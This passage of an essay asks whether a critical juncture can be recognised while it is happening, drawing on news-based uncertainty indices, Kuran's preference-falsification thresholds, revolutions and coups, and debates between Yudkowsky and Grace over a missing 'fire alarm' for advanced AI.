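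After removing duplicates, Hartley had 10,393 articles with usable text. He trained language models on 70 per cent of them, adjusted the settings on another 20 per cent, and tested the models on the remaining 10 per cent. The keyword rule had found 45 per cent of the articles that the human readers marked, while the best language model found 82 per cent. Such a model gives each article a probability. The researcher then chooses a threshold above which an article counts, and calculates the share of the newspaper's articles that pass it.

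Keywords would probably be even less reliable for detecting uncertainty about institutions, because an article about whether the House of Lords would give up its veto might never use the word "uncertain".

Callen and colleagues report that their index rises earlier before the First World War than established indices of geopolitical and economic risk. If that holds up, it is impressive, since the bond market stayed mostly calm until late July 1914. But British institutions were in dispute in those years for reasons that had little to do with Germany. The Lords lost their absolute veto in 1911, and by the spring of 1914 Ulster unionists were arming against Irish home rule and some army officers had said they would resign rather than enforce it. A newspaper full of such stories would produce a high reading whether or not a European war was coming, and that reading would be correct as a signal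 about Ireland.

They also compare the index with those established measures in the present, and find that it gives a warning the others don't, perhaps because the others measure something else. For *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) had a language model score 4.6 million articles from three American newspapers for geopolitical risk, using the definition from an older, widely used keyword index. They told the model to score purely domestic events, such as elections and protests, as zero unless they affect international tensions or cross-border conflicts. A constitutional crisis in London would therefore usually score zero. The economic policy uncertainty index would count articles about the crisis only if they also mentioned the economy. So the *Times* index could be right about institutions without the others being wrong about war or economic policy.

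The warning is that institutional uncertainty "today" in the United States and Britain is "as elevated as it was in the early 1940s". The paper came out in July 2026, but the archive ends in 2019, so on these data "today" cannot be later than 2019. That year, Parliament was deadlocked over leaving the European Union, the British Supreme Court annulled the government's suspension of Parliament, and the House of Representatives impeached President Trump. The measurement cannot reflect the pandemic, the storming of the Capitol in January 2021, or later events.

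An equal reading also does not mean that the same institutions are in doubt, because a single number for a whole country cannot show which institutions are open to change. Britain feared invasion in the early 1940s, yet Parliament and the monarchy survived the war, so for them the period was at most a near miss. In the same years, officials drew up plans for the welfare state and the United Nations that did leave a legacy.

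### How much depends on the classifier

Using the original keyword index, Hartley reproduced an earlier finding that stock returns are lower when policy uncertainty is higher. When he used language models to classify the articles instead, the resulting indices matched the human readers better but did not show this relationship. He traced part of the difference to borderline articles, where policy uncertainty overlaps with war.

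The same overlap could greatly affect the comparison with the early 1940s. A report on the fall of France in June 1940 was about a battle, but also about whether British self-government would survive the year. If a classifier includes thousands of articles like this, the war years will look extremely uncertain. A stricter classifier would exclude many of them and make 2019 look more uncertain by comparison. Human readers cannot fully settle which articles to include, because they disagree about them too.

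Comparisons across decades also depend on what researchers divide the number of relevant articles by. Buliskeria, Baxa and Šestořád (2024) studied the economic policy uncertainty indices for Germany, France and Britain, which show long-run trends that do not appear in other European countries or in other measures of uncertainty. The trends became less pronounced when they divided by the number of articles about economic policy instead of the number of all articles.

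An invented example shows how this could affect a newspaper that has changed as much as *The Times*. Suppose an issue from 1941 has 200 articles, of which 100 are about politics and 20 express uncertainty about institutions. An issue from 2019 has 400 articles, with far more on sport and lifestyle. It still has 100 about politics, but 30 now express uncertainty. Both ways of calculating the change are defensible, but uncertainty falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent as a share of all articles and rises from 20 to 30 per cent as a share of political articles.

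Language models can also introduce hindsight, a problem that keyword counts mostly avoid. Their training data includes text from many periods, including histories of the First World War. A model that reads an article from the spring of 1914 might treat a vague remark as a sign of danger because it has learned what followed, and some of the apparent early signal would then be hindsight. The effect may be small, since deciding whether an article expresses uncertainty is a much narrower task than predicting a war. Hartley also ran a version trained on articles up to 2005 and tested on later ones. This guards against learning from later examples, but not against the influence of text already in the underlying model's training data. A model trained only on text from before 1914 would give a cleaner test.

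Iacoviello and Tong acknowledge that using a language model makes an index less transparent because, unlike a list of keywords, the reasons for a model's score can't be fully checked. They publish their instructions, set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, and compare its scores with their own reading of sample articles. That seems a reasonable standard for the *Times* index too. Publishing several versions with different thresholds would help even more. If the late 2010s match the early 1940s in all of them, the comparison deserves much more weight than it would from a single version.

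### Whose uncertainty a newspaper records

For much of its history, *The Times* was written for politicians, officials and businessmen. An index that relies on it may rise when such people feel threatened and stay flat when miners or colonial subjects expect a change. The European Central Bank (2026) notes that a news index of trade policy uncertainty may partly reflect shifts in media attention and policy changes that have already happened. Similarly, an index based on *The Times* can rise because editors become more interested in constitutional questions, even if nobody's expectations have changed.

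The elite readership of *The Times* is sometimes an advantage. If Ertman is right that a few people settled the Reform Act, a newspaper that such people read and argued with is a fairly good guide to what they thought possible. The advantage mostly disappears when the index is used to measure openness in the United States, because *The Times* was reporting on foreign institutions for British readers. No general newspaper is likely to be much use for detecting the small legal changes that worried Tarrow, which spread through court filings for years before most people heard of them.

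State control of the press makes newspaper-based measures even less reliable. *How Media Shape Policy Uncertainty* (Wadud, 2026) compares two indices of economic policy uncertainty in China, one from mainland newspapers and one from Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. In the mainland index, uncertainty carried over less strongly from one period to the next, and the strength of that carryover changed more over time. Both indices are supposed to measure the same country's uncertainty, so at least one of them must partly reflect the press that produced it. Wadud attributes the gap to state control of the media. If control can distort reporting on economic policy, it presumably distorts reporting on the regime's survival even more.

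Using several newspapers gives some protection where the press is reasonably free. *Economic Uncertainty and Divisive Politics* (2024), by Sandra García-Uribe, Hannes Mueller and Carlos Sanz, uses an index of economic policy uncertainty in two Spanish newspapers from 1905 to 1945. In both, uncertainty rose sharply before the civil war broke out in July 1936. Coverage of four divisive issues rose with it: class conflict, regional separatism, the power of the army and the role of the church. These were largely questions about who would hold power under the Spanish Republic, and the two sides soon fought over all of them. So although the index was designed for economic policy, it seems to have picked up doubt about institutions.

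The newspapers agree, so one editor's preoccupations are unlikely to have produced the rise. But Spain is a single country whose war everybody already knew about, and we cannot learn from this result how often uncertainty jumps like this and no war follows. A count of articles also cannot show whether Spaniards in early 1936 were unsure what was coming or had split into camps that each expected to win, because newspapers would have sounded uncertain in either case.

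### Uncertainty where local choices decide nothing

Belief dispersion can also be high among people who have little influence over the outcome, such as farmers predicting next year's rainfall. Much of what decided the Afghan war happened in Washington. The news that moved Afghan opinion most clearly was about American troop numbers, and in 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw in a deal with the Taliban that the Afghan government did not sign. An Afghan minister would have been wrong to infer from the poll that his own choices could settle the country's future.

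Defenders of the method can reply that the definition requires only that somebody's choices mattered, and somebody's did. On that view, Afghanistan may have been at a critical juncture in which foreigners held most of the power to choose. The reply works, but defenders who make it must accept that dispersion alone does not show who can affect the outcome, which is what a participant deciding whether to act most needs to know.

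A better survey could ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose people in two countries all give a new constitution a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Interviewers then ask what the chance would be if the main parties signed a power-sharing agreement, and what it would be if they refused. In one country people say 50 per cent either way, because they think a neighbouring power will decide the outcome. In the other they say 80 per cent with the agreement and 20 per cent without. Belief dispersion is identical in the two countries, but only people in the second think the parties' choice matters. Respondents could be mistaken about this, and experts might judge it better than the general public. Still, conditional questions are much closer to Capoccia and Kelemen's definition than a question about the outcome alone.

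It is also hard to show that an openness index was wrong. Callen and colleagues consider it a strength that their index can be high when institutions did not formally change, because it can then pick up near misses. But in a false alarm, too, the index rises and the institution survives. If every such case is treated as a near miss, no reading can count against the index.

Historians could settle the question by using archives to answer Capoccia's questions about a sample of high readings, including how close the people in charge came to choosing differently. The sample would need to include low readings too, and ideally the historians wouldn't know which were which. If leaders came close to another decision about as often in the quiet years as in the uncertain ones, the index would be recording anxiety rather than openness.

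The low readings matter because people can also be confident about an institution that is about to fall. This is most likely under governments that punish dissent, where people misjudge what others think because so many hide their opinions. A survey there could find almost everyone confident in the regime a few weeks before it collapsed.

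## The view that participants make the juncture through their beliefs

Callen and colleagues treat dispersed beliefs as a sign that institutions are open to change, while other scholars think beliefs help make them so. In their view, if enough people conclude that the old rules no longer hold, the rules stop holding, so recognizing the juncture helps bring it about. Charles Kurzman, an American sociologist who studies the Iranian revolution, holds a strong version of this view. Muhlberger (2009), in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran, by Charles Kurzman*, quotes his remark that the fabric of social life "survives only through our collective expectation that it will survive". If he is right, an institution can be fragile for years without anyone noticing, because everyone expects it to last and behaves accordingly.

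### The Bastille, July 1789

The historian William Sewell made the best-known case for this view in a 1996 article on the fall of the Bastille, later included in his book *Logics of History*. By July 1789 two authorities in France claimed to act for the nation. The deputies of the Third Estate, who represented the commoners, had declared themselves a National Assembly in June. King Louis XVI had seemed to give way, but he was gathering troops around Paris and Versailles.

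On 11 July he dismissed his popular finance minister, Jacques Necker. When the news reached Paris the next day, crowds clashed with cavalry and burned the customs posts that taxed goods entering the city. On the 13th the city's electors set up a committee and a militia. On the 14th a crowd took some 30,000 muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital, and went on to the Bastille for gunpowder. About a hundred attackers died before the garrison surrendered. The crowd then killed the governor and paraded his head on a pike.

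The news dismayed the deputies at Versailles, most of whom were men of property. But the next morning the king came to the Assembly and promised to withdraw the troops, and Parisians cheered the deputies who told them of his promise. The king recalled Necker on the 16th, and on the 17th he went to the city hall and accepted a cockade from the new mayor. The deputies had got what they wanted because of a crowd that had killed people.

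Over the following week the deputies worked out what to think of the crowd that had taken the Bastille. On 20 July the comte de Lally-Tollendal asked the Assembly to condemn the disorder around Paris. Robespierre objected that the rising had won liberty with little bloodshed. Two days later a crowd murdered a royal official, Foulon, and his son-in-law Bertier. Most deputies wanted to deplore these killings but not the taking of the Bastille, so they needed a reason why the earlier violence had been legitimate. They reasoned that the people itself had acted on 14 July.

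woborders.blog's *Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015) quotes the passages in which Sewell divides this reasoning into two steps. The deputies first took the attack as an expression of the nation's will. They could do so, Sewell argues, "because sovereignty was up for grabs": the Assembly had declared the people sovereign but had not yet established that it alone spoke for them. They then took the attack as an act that put a new regime in place. In Sewell's account, this combination gave the word "revolution" its modern meaning. There is a famous story that on the night the Bastille fell, the duc de Liancourt told the king that this was no revolt but a revolution. If Sewell is right, the story is a little too good, because the word did not yet mean quite that.

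Many ordinary citizens also thought they had seen a break with the past. *Un dépôt précieux*, a study of Bastille relics, describes models carved from the fortress's stones, and medals and buttons made from the prisoners' irons. The relics are good evidence of what people were willing to believe, though the contractor who demolished the fortress made a career of supplying them.

Sewell's argument explains only part of what happened that week. The king's commanders doubted that their soldiers would fire on Parisians, and the king gave way on the 15th, before the deputies had agreed on what the event meant. He would have lost control of Paris whatever they called it. Their interpretation mattered more for another institution, the rule about who may act for the nation. Later crowds, including the one that brought down the monarchy in August 1792, also claimed to act for the nation.

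### The strikes of 1978–79

Colin Hay, a British political scientist, makes a similar argument about a much less violent event. In the winter of 1978–79, James Callaghan's Labour government tried to hold pay rises to 5 per cent while prices were rising by more than 8 per cent a year. Lorry drivers, refuse collectors and many other workers went on strike. In *Chronicles of a Death Foretold*, Hay calls this "Winter of Discontent" in many respects a "manufactured crisis", because people experienced it and responded to it through a particular story. According to a British Academy report on a discussion of his paper, the story was that the unions were holding an overloaded state to ransom, and that worn-out Keynesian economics had made this possible. Hay thinks the evidence fits this story badly, but that the winter still marked the end of the post-war consensus because people acted on the story.

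The winter's most famous phrase shows how such a story can form. On 10 January 1979 Callaghan flew home from a summit in the Caribbean. When a reporter at Heathrow asked him about the situation, he said he did not think other people in the world would share the view that there was mounting chaos. As Shepherd recounts in *Labour Wasn't Working*, *The Sun* reported this under the headline "Crisis? What Crisis?"

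Callaghan never said those words, and they weren't new. Turner (2008), in *Crisis and Discontent*, traces them to the 1973 film of *The Day of the Jackal* and notes that the *Daily Mail* used them as a headline that winter, during the oil crisis. London's *Evening Standard* also used "winter of discontent" in a headline in February 1974. The emergency then was arguably worse. Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, had put much of industry on a three-day week during a dispute with the miners, and he called an election on the question of who governed Britain. He lost office, but the post-war settlement survived.

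So the same labels had very different effects five years apart. One likely reason is that in 1974 the people warning of a crisis of the state were in government, so voters could blame them. In 1979 the warning came from the opposition, whose programme of weaker unions and a smaller state looked like the remedy. The opposition also soon got a chance to win power, because Callaghan lost a confidence vote by a single vote in March. Margaret Thatcher won the election in May.

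Hay's case is weaker for economic policy than for the unions. Callaghan had already told his party in 1976 that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession, and he accepted spending cuts that year in return for a loan from the International Monetary Fund. The winter more plausibly affected the law on strikes, which Conservative governments rewrote in the 1980s and Labour mostly kept after 1997. The effect of the story is also hard to separate from the effect of the strikes. Labour and the Conservatives were fairly close in the polls in the autumn of 1978, and the Conservatives were far ahead by February, but voters might have changed their minds because of disruption such as uncollected rubbish, whatever the newspapers said about it.

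### Ackerman's constitutional moments

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman treats public recognition as something like a procedure. He argues that Americans usually leave politics to politicians, but that on rare occasions a movement asks them to change their fundamental law and enough of them pay attention and agree. They can do this without formally amending the Constitution. The blog post *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (emptywheel, 2026) quotes his five phases: signaling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating.

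Ackerman's latest example is the civil rights era. The Supreme Court gave the signal in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), when it ruled against segregated schools. A contributor to the law blog Balkinization (2014) points out that this was unusual, because the signal in Ackerman's earlier cases came from Congress or the president. The proposal was the Civil Rights Act, and the triggering election came in 1964, when Lyndon Johnson won a landslide over Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Act. Congress then passed laws on voting rights and housing, and Richard Nixon left the main statutes standing after 1968. Opponents had several chances to reverse the change but failed or declined to use them.

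Participants can use the scheme to ask which phase they have reached, and it allows for failure. Ackerman treats Ronald Reagan's presidency as a failed constitutional moment. Reagan announced that he sought fundamental change, but in 1987 the Senate rejected Robert Bork, whom he had nominated to the Supreme Court to help bring it about. Ackerman may have judged too early, since later conservative majorities on the Court did much of what Bork's supporters had hoped for.

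Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* objects that people making higher law must know they are making it, and that Ackerman's process gives them no notice. A ballot for a formal amendment would be labeled as one, but someone who voted for Johnson in 1964 may simply have wanted to keep Goldwater away from nuclear weapons. Ackerman, in Balkinization's *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014), defends the idea that these were "self-conscious acts of popular sovereignty". That is easy to accept for the marchers and for members of Congress, who argued about fundamental change for years, but much harder to show for the 43 million people who voted for Johnson.

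### Kuran's thresholds

Sewell's deputies, Thatcher's Conservatives and the civil rights movement could all say in public what they wanted. Where speaking out is dangerous, people hide their opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Pretending is unpleasant, he explained in an interview with Yascha Mounk, but people who speak out may lose their jobs or go to prison. Joining the opposition becomes safer as more people join. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before they will join.

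Kuran's example has ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, which puts 10 per cent of the population in opposition. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there. But if a bad day with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, they join too, bringing the total to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. The last person stays at home because they would join only if everyone else already had.

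Small changes to the example show how little an observer could have told beforehand:

| Thresholds | Protesters at first | After one 20 falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 9 |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, then nine people at 20 | 1 | 10 |

In the second population, one person is slightly more cautious, and the protest stops growing at two people. In the third, almost everybody is much more willing to rebel than in the first. Yet before the change, all three populations look the same, with one protester and nine loyal citizens. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) notes that in such models, identical triggers can fizzle out or set off a mass movement.

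The first population is open in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, because one person's choice can decide whether one or nine people protest. But none of the ten has any reason to think it is. The openness here exists before anyone believes in it, which is a problem for the strongest version of the view that beliefs make the juncture. Beliefs begin to matter at the next step, when each person reacts to how many others seem to have changed sides.

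Real people also see only part of the population, such as their street and workplace, and perhaps foreign television. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse*, a study that turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation, varied how much citizens knew about everyone else. With some refinements, the theory reproduced the historical pattern, in which such cascades are rare but sweep away almost everything when they happen. Since the theory needed refinements, the example of ten numbers in a row shouldn't be taken too literally. A government can also raise people's thresholds again, for instance by shooting early protesters.

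### What East Germans had expected

In the autumn of 1989, demonstrations in Leipzig grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people within weeks, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. For *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991), Kuran had the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organization, survey East Germans between 17 February and 15 March 1990. Interviewers asked them whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

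Kuran cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showing that people usually overestimate how well they foresaw something, so the true share who expected the revolution may have been even lower than 5 per cent. But the question was about a *peaceful* revolution. Someone who had expected an uprising and a massacre, as in Beijing that June, could truthfully have said no.

West Germans could speak freely, and their expectations had shifted somewhat. In surveys collected in Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 7 per cent said in 1983 that they definitely or probably expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. In 1989, with reform under way in Poland and the Soviet Union, 23 per cent did. More of them recognized the exodus of East Germans through Hungary as historic. While it was under way, at the turn of September and October 1989, Allensbach asked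 whether history books would describe it as a national event. *Surveys Show a Strong Sense of Cohesion after Four Decades of Division* (Noelle-Neumann, 1989) reports that 60 per cent thought they would.

The protesters seem to have been unusually hopeful. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, using other surveys from 1990, concludes that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. Their success doesn't show that their estimate was accurate, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. If he is right, their overestimate helped them succeed, because people with a more accurate view of the odds might have stayed at home. However, the protesters were recalling their hopes after they had won, so they may have remembered being more hopeful than they were.

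Communist governments collected opinion data but kept it secret. In Czechoslovakia, the official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends". In Leipzig, an institute for youth research recorded a steep fall in young people's attachment to the state during the late 1980s. Someone with access to its figures would have known that support was weakening, but not how many people had to be on the street before the rest would join them.

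### Confusion in Iran

Kurzman thinks even a perfectly honest survey would have failed in Iran. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* (Kurzman 2004) draws on his interviews with people who had lived through the revolution of 1978–79, and on memoirs, newspapers and security police reports. He found that almost everyone, including many of the revolutionaries, was confused about what would happen. On 22 October 1978 Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the shah, visited Ayatollah Khomeini near Paris and proposed that the opposition take part in elections the following summer, then win executive power step by step. Khomeini insisted that the revolution would soon succeed completely. Bazargan thought this ignored the obvious problems, starting with the Americans. Less than four months later the monarchy had fallen and Bazargan was Khomeini's prime minister.

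Khomeini's agents in Tehran were less sure than he was. Until the victory they wrote nothing down, in case the state recovered. Khomeini himself may not have been making a forecast. When a visitor asked him in December what would happen if the army went on killing people, he replied that their duty was to struggle and that the result was with God.

Kurzman distinguishes this confusion from ordinary uncertainty. We do not know who will win a football match, but we know the rules and that the match will end. Confusion begins when people sense that the rules have changed. Kurzman defines it as "the recognition of deinstitutionalization", which is very close to recognizing openness. Iranians who felt it started political conversations with strangers to try to find out what others would do. In November 1978 the security police reported that everyone was asking everyone what was going to happen.

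People's beliefs about others affected what they did. A worker at a cement factory said he spoke up once he was certain that people were not for the shah. Kurzman also cites surveys of a Dutch union campaign, the West German movement against nuclear power and the East German protests that found people were more likely to join if they expected a larger crowd. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people who have decided to march like to think that others will join them.

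So far this agrees with Kuran. But Kuran's theory is mainly about people who had hidden their real wishes, and Kurzman objects that many people's wishes in Iran changed. In early September 1978, Bazargan still wanted a constitutional monarchy and doubted that religious scholars could run a government. One left-wing woman joined a demonstration of millions and came away thinking that Islam was a great religion because it made everything possible. A survey in 1977 could not have found preferences that these people did not yet have, and they could not have said how big a crowd would have to be before they joined it. Kurzman, who studies revolutions, says that he could not answer that question about his own country.

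Surveys of the kind that Callen and colleagues propose have a timing problem. In 1977 most Iranians would have been too frightened to answer, and those who answered honestly would probably have said that the shah was there to stay, so dispersion would have been low. By November 1978 it would have been very high, but the security police had already noticed and reported the change without a survey. The monarchy fell about three months after that report, which is still long enough for a warning to be of some use to a general or a party leader deciding what to do.

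Kurzman goes further and suspects that no explanation of the revolution is consistent with the evidence of confusion. If some cause was powerful enough to bring down the shah, he asks, why did Iranians agonize over what would happen next? He uses such evidence to challenge several standard explanations. Protesters in 1978 still feared the state and came out anyway, which counts against the view that a weakened state gave them an opportunity. Radicals complained that leading clerics shooed them away, and they gained control of most mosques only as the movement grew, so he also doubts explanations based on the mosque network.

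This does not follow. In Kuran's example, all ten people would be astonished by what happened, although it had a definite cause. The historian Nikki Keddie, whom Kurzman quotes, makes the same point about hurricanes, whose development scientists can trace even when they could not have forecast them. In *The improbable revolt*, a review of Kurzman's book, Guppy lists causes that Kurzman leaves out, such as the shah's cancer, which made him even more indecisive, and the army's lack of equipment for controlling crowds. Either could affect what happened to the protesters whether or not they knew about it.

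### Why most declarations fail

Most declarations of a critical juncture don't open one, though one might expect a loud enough declaration to do so if participants make junctures by believing in them. The Open University's list of later events called "winters of discontent" includes the Soviet Union's troubles, those of American Republicans in 1990, and a bad spell on the London railways in 1991. By 1992 a Scottish newspaper was warning of a winter of winters of discontent.

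Politicians have good reasons to declare turning points whether or not they believe in them. An opposition leader who says that this election will decide the country's future gives supporters a reason to turn out. A ruler who declares an emergency may get emergency powers. Such declarations are weak evidence of openness, because the same people would make them in quiet times. Sincere belief isn't enough either. On 17 June 2009, during huge protests in Iran over a disputed election, Kurzman wrote that the biggest similarity with 1978 was the widespread confusion about what would come next. He added that within a year people would call the result inevitable, whatever it was. The government suppressed the protests. By then it had a large force equipped to break up crowds, which rather supports Guppy.

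Plotters of military coups often begin by declaring that they have already won. The essay *Power Lies Trembling* describes the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who spent hundreds of hours interviewing people on both sides of coups in Ghana, where there were ten attempts between 1966 and 1983. Singh argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers, so each does what he expects the rest to do. This is why plotters head for the radio station. When they confidently announce that the coup has succeeded, every garrison hears the claim and knows that the others have heard it too. If nobody contradicts it, obeying the new government becomes the safe choice.

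In this account, a declaration must change what people expect of one another, and those who could enforce the old rules must go along with it. Private discontent is not enough, nor is a public claim that listeners doubt. In July 1789 the king had already promised to withdraw his troops before the deputies settled on their reading, so he could hardly use force against it. Heath's warning in 1974 reached everyone, but voters did not give him the majority he needed to act on it. The repeated elections in Ackerman's theory serve a similar purpose, since each one shows the losers how many people are on the other side.

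A participant can watch for some signs that others expect the change. Preparations by a minister, a judge or a colonel who would lose by it are stronger evidence than another announcement from its supporters. Even these preparations can mislead, because officials sometimes hedge against changes that never come.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders announced on television that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev to hold the Soviet Union together. They controlled the army, the security service and the broadcasters. But the hands of their front man, Gennady Yanayev, shook visibly at their press conference, and the evening news showed the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, defying them from the top of a tank. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win now had reason to doubt the plotters would, and key units refused to attack the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed in three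 days, and the juncture it opened was different from the one its leaders had declared. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up.

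## The view that one must act without recognizing the moment

Some writers think it is a mistake to try to recognize a critical juncture before acting, because proof may come only when it is too late to choose. They think people should act on their current estimate of the odds. The Soviet officers who held back in August 1991 could still choose a side once they saw how the coup was going, but others who wait may not get that chance. These writers have argued this most fully about artificial intelligence (AI), where they fear that governments will wait for an agreed sign of danger that never comes.

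### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in a 2017 essay that people must act without recognizing the moment. He begins with an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students answered questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough.

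Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone wants to look calm, glances at the others, and sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The plotters' radio broadcast in Singh's account of coups works in much the same way.

He argues that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Progress depends on what the best-informed researchers know, but most researchers judge by what they know themselves, so AGI will look distant to them until someone else builds it. They also judge by how hard their work feels, and frontier work always feels hard. When a machine does something impressive, people can conclude the task was easier than they had thought, as many did about chess after the computer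 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who says "later" this year will have the same reason to say it next year. He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date and agreed on what to do at that probability. If acting would then feel easy, their doubt was about other people's reactions, and more evidence about AI won't remove it.

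He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One doubted that any system would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held, but only just, since language models reached about 90 per cent in 2019. Someone relying on it would have had very little warning.

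### Flight and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky's historical examples are a little weaker than he makes them. He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. The evidence is Wilbur's 1908 confession, quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, that he had said "man would not fly for 50 years". He was recalling a low point, after their glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. Their 1902 glider flew well, and they began planning a machine with an engine. So Wilbur was badly wrong in 1901, but he changed his view before the powered flight. Outsiders were further off than Wilbur. The same article quotes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial predicting that mathematicians and mechanics would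 need one to ten million years to build a machine that would really fly.

His second example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story at more length in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried that a chain reaction might lead to bombs. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said the possibility was remote, about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

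The story comes from Szilard (1968), whose *Reminiscences* were transcribed from tapes he made about twenty years after the event. If he remembered it correctly, Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely but not impossible. Fermi soon had reason to revise that estimate. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, and Fermi's own experiment then showed them too. Within months Fermi and Szilard were testing whether uranium and water could sustain a reaction.

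In the third example, Yudkowsky says Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about the ways of transforming atoms that physicists knew then, and he was right about those. By his own account, Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of a neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But even Szilard gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same week, chemists in Berlin were discovering that uranium splits. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

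The examples support the more limited claim that people close to a discovery can misjudge it badly until shortly before it arrives. But they also show people acting without an alarm. Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a bomb and for Szilard meant assuming it would work and taking precautions. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted, and in October Roosevelt appointed a committee. Nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction was possible, and most people first heard of atomic bombs six years later, after Hiroshima.

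### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm or are waiting for one. Grace (2021) agrees that people respond to danger more slowly when they are with others, but argues that fire alarms don't reliably prevent this delay. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. An evacuation specialist said that diners who had paid for their meals saw the smoke and heard the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating.

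She also questions whether embarrassment explains the original experiment. The students who stayed said they had not thought there was a fire. They thought the smoke was steam or came from the air conditioning, and two suspected a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure if they believed others could hear it too, although nobody could see how they responded. Some of them may have inferred from other people's inaction that nothing needed doing.

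In Grace's account, groups usually come to act through gradual escalation. Somebody wonders aloud about a smell, somebody else goes to look, and the first person to leave makes it easier for the next. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then restricted the chemicals responsible. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA also grew out of a few people's worries about particular experiments, and some scientists opposed them to the end.

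Her advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. Someone who thinks the evidence about AI does not yet justify action should ask how much of their calm comes from the people around them, correct for it, and keep looking at the evidence, but they should not change their mind merely because no alarm will sound.

Events since 2017 fit Grace's account of embarrassment better than Yudkowsky's. By February 2026, experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organizations were advising on a public report with a section on humans losing control of AI. Yudkowsky's account fits better on the lack of agreement, since the same report treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as all plausible. In Grace's best example, the ozone layer, thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol. She admits that gradual escalation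 doesn't look obviously adequate for AI, and suspects that coordinated action will come too late.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

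In the first edition, the worry about acting early was that measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The new edition adds that they might be harmful and that governments might entrench them. A harmful rule that is hard to repeal can do damage for decades, which is worse than wasting some money and effort on an unnecessary one.

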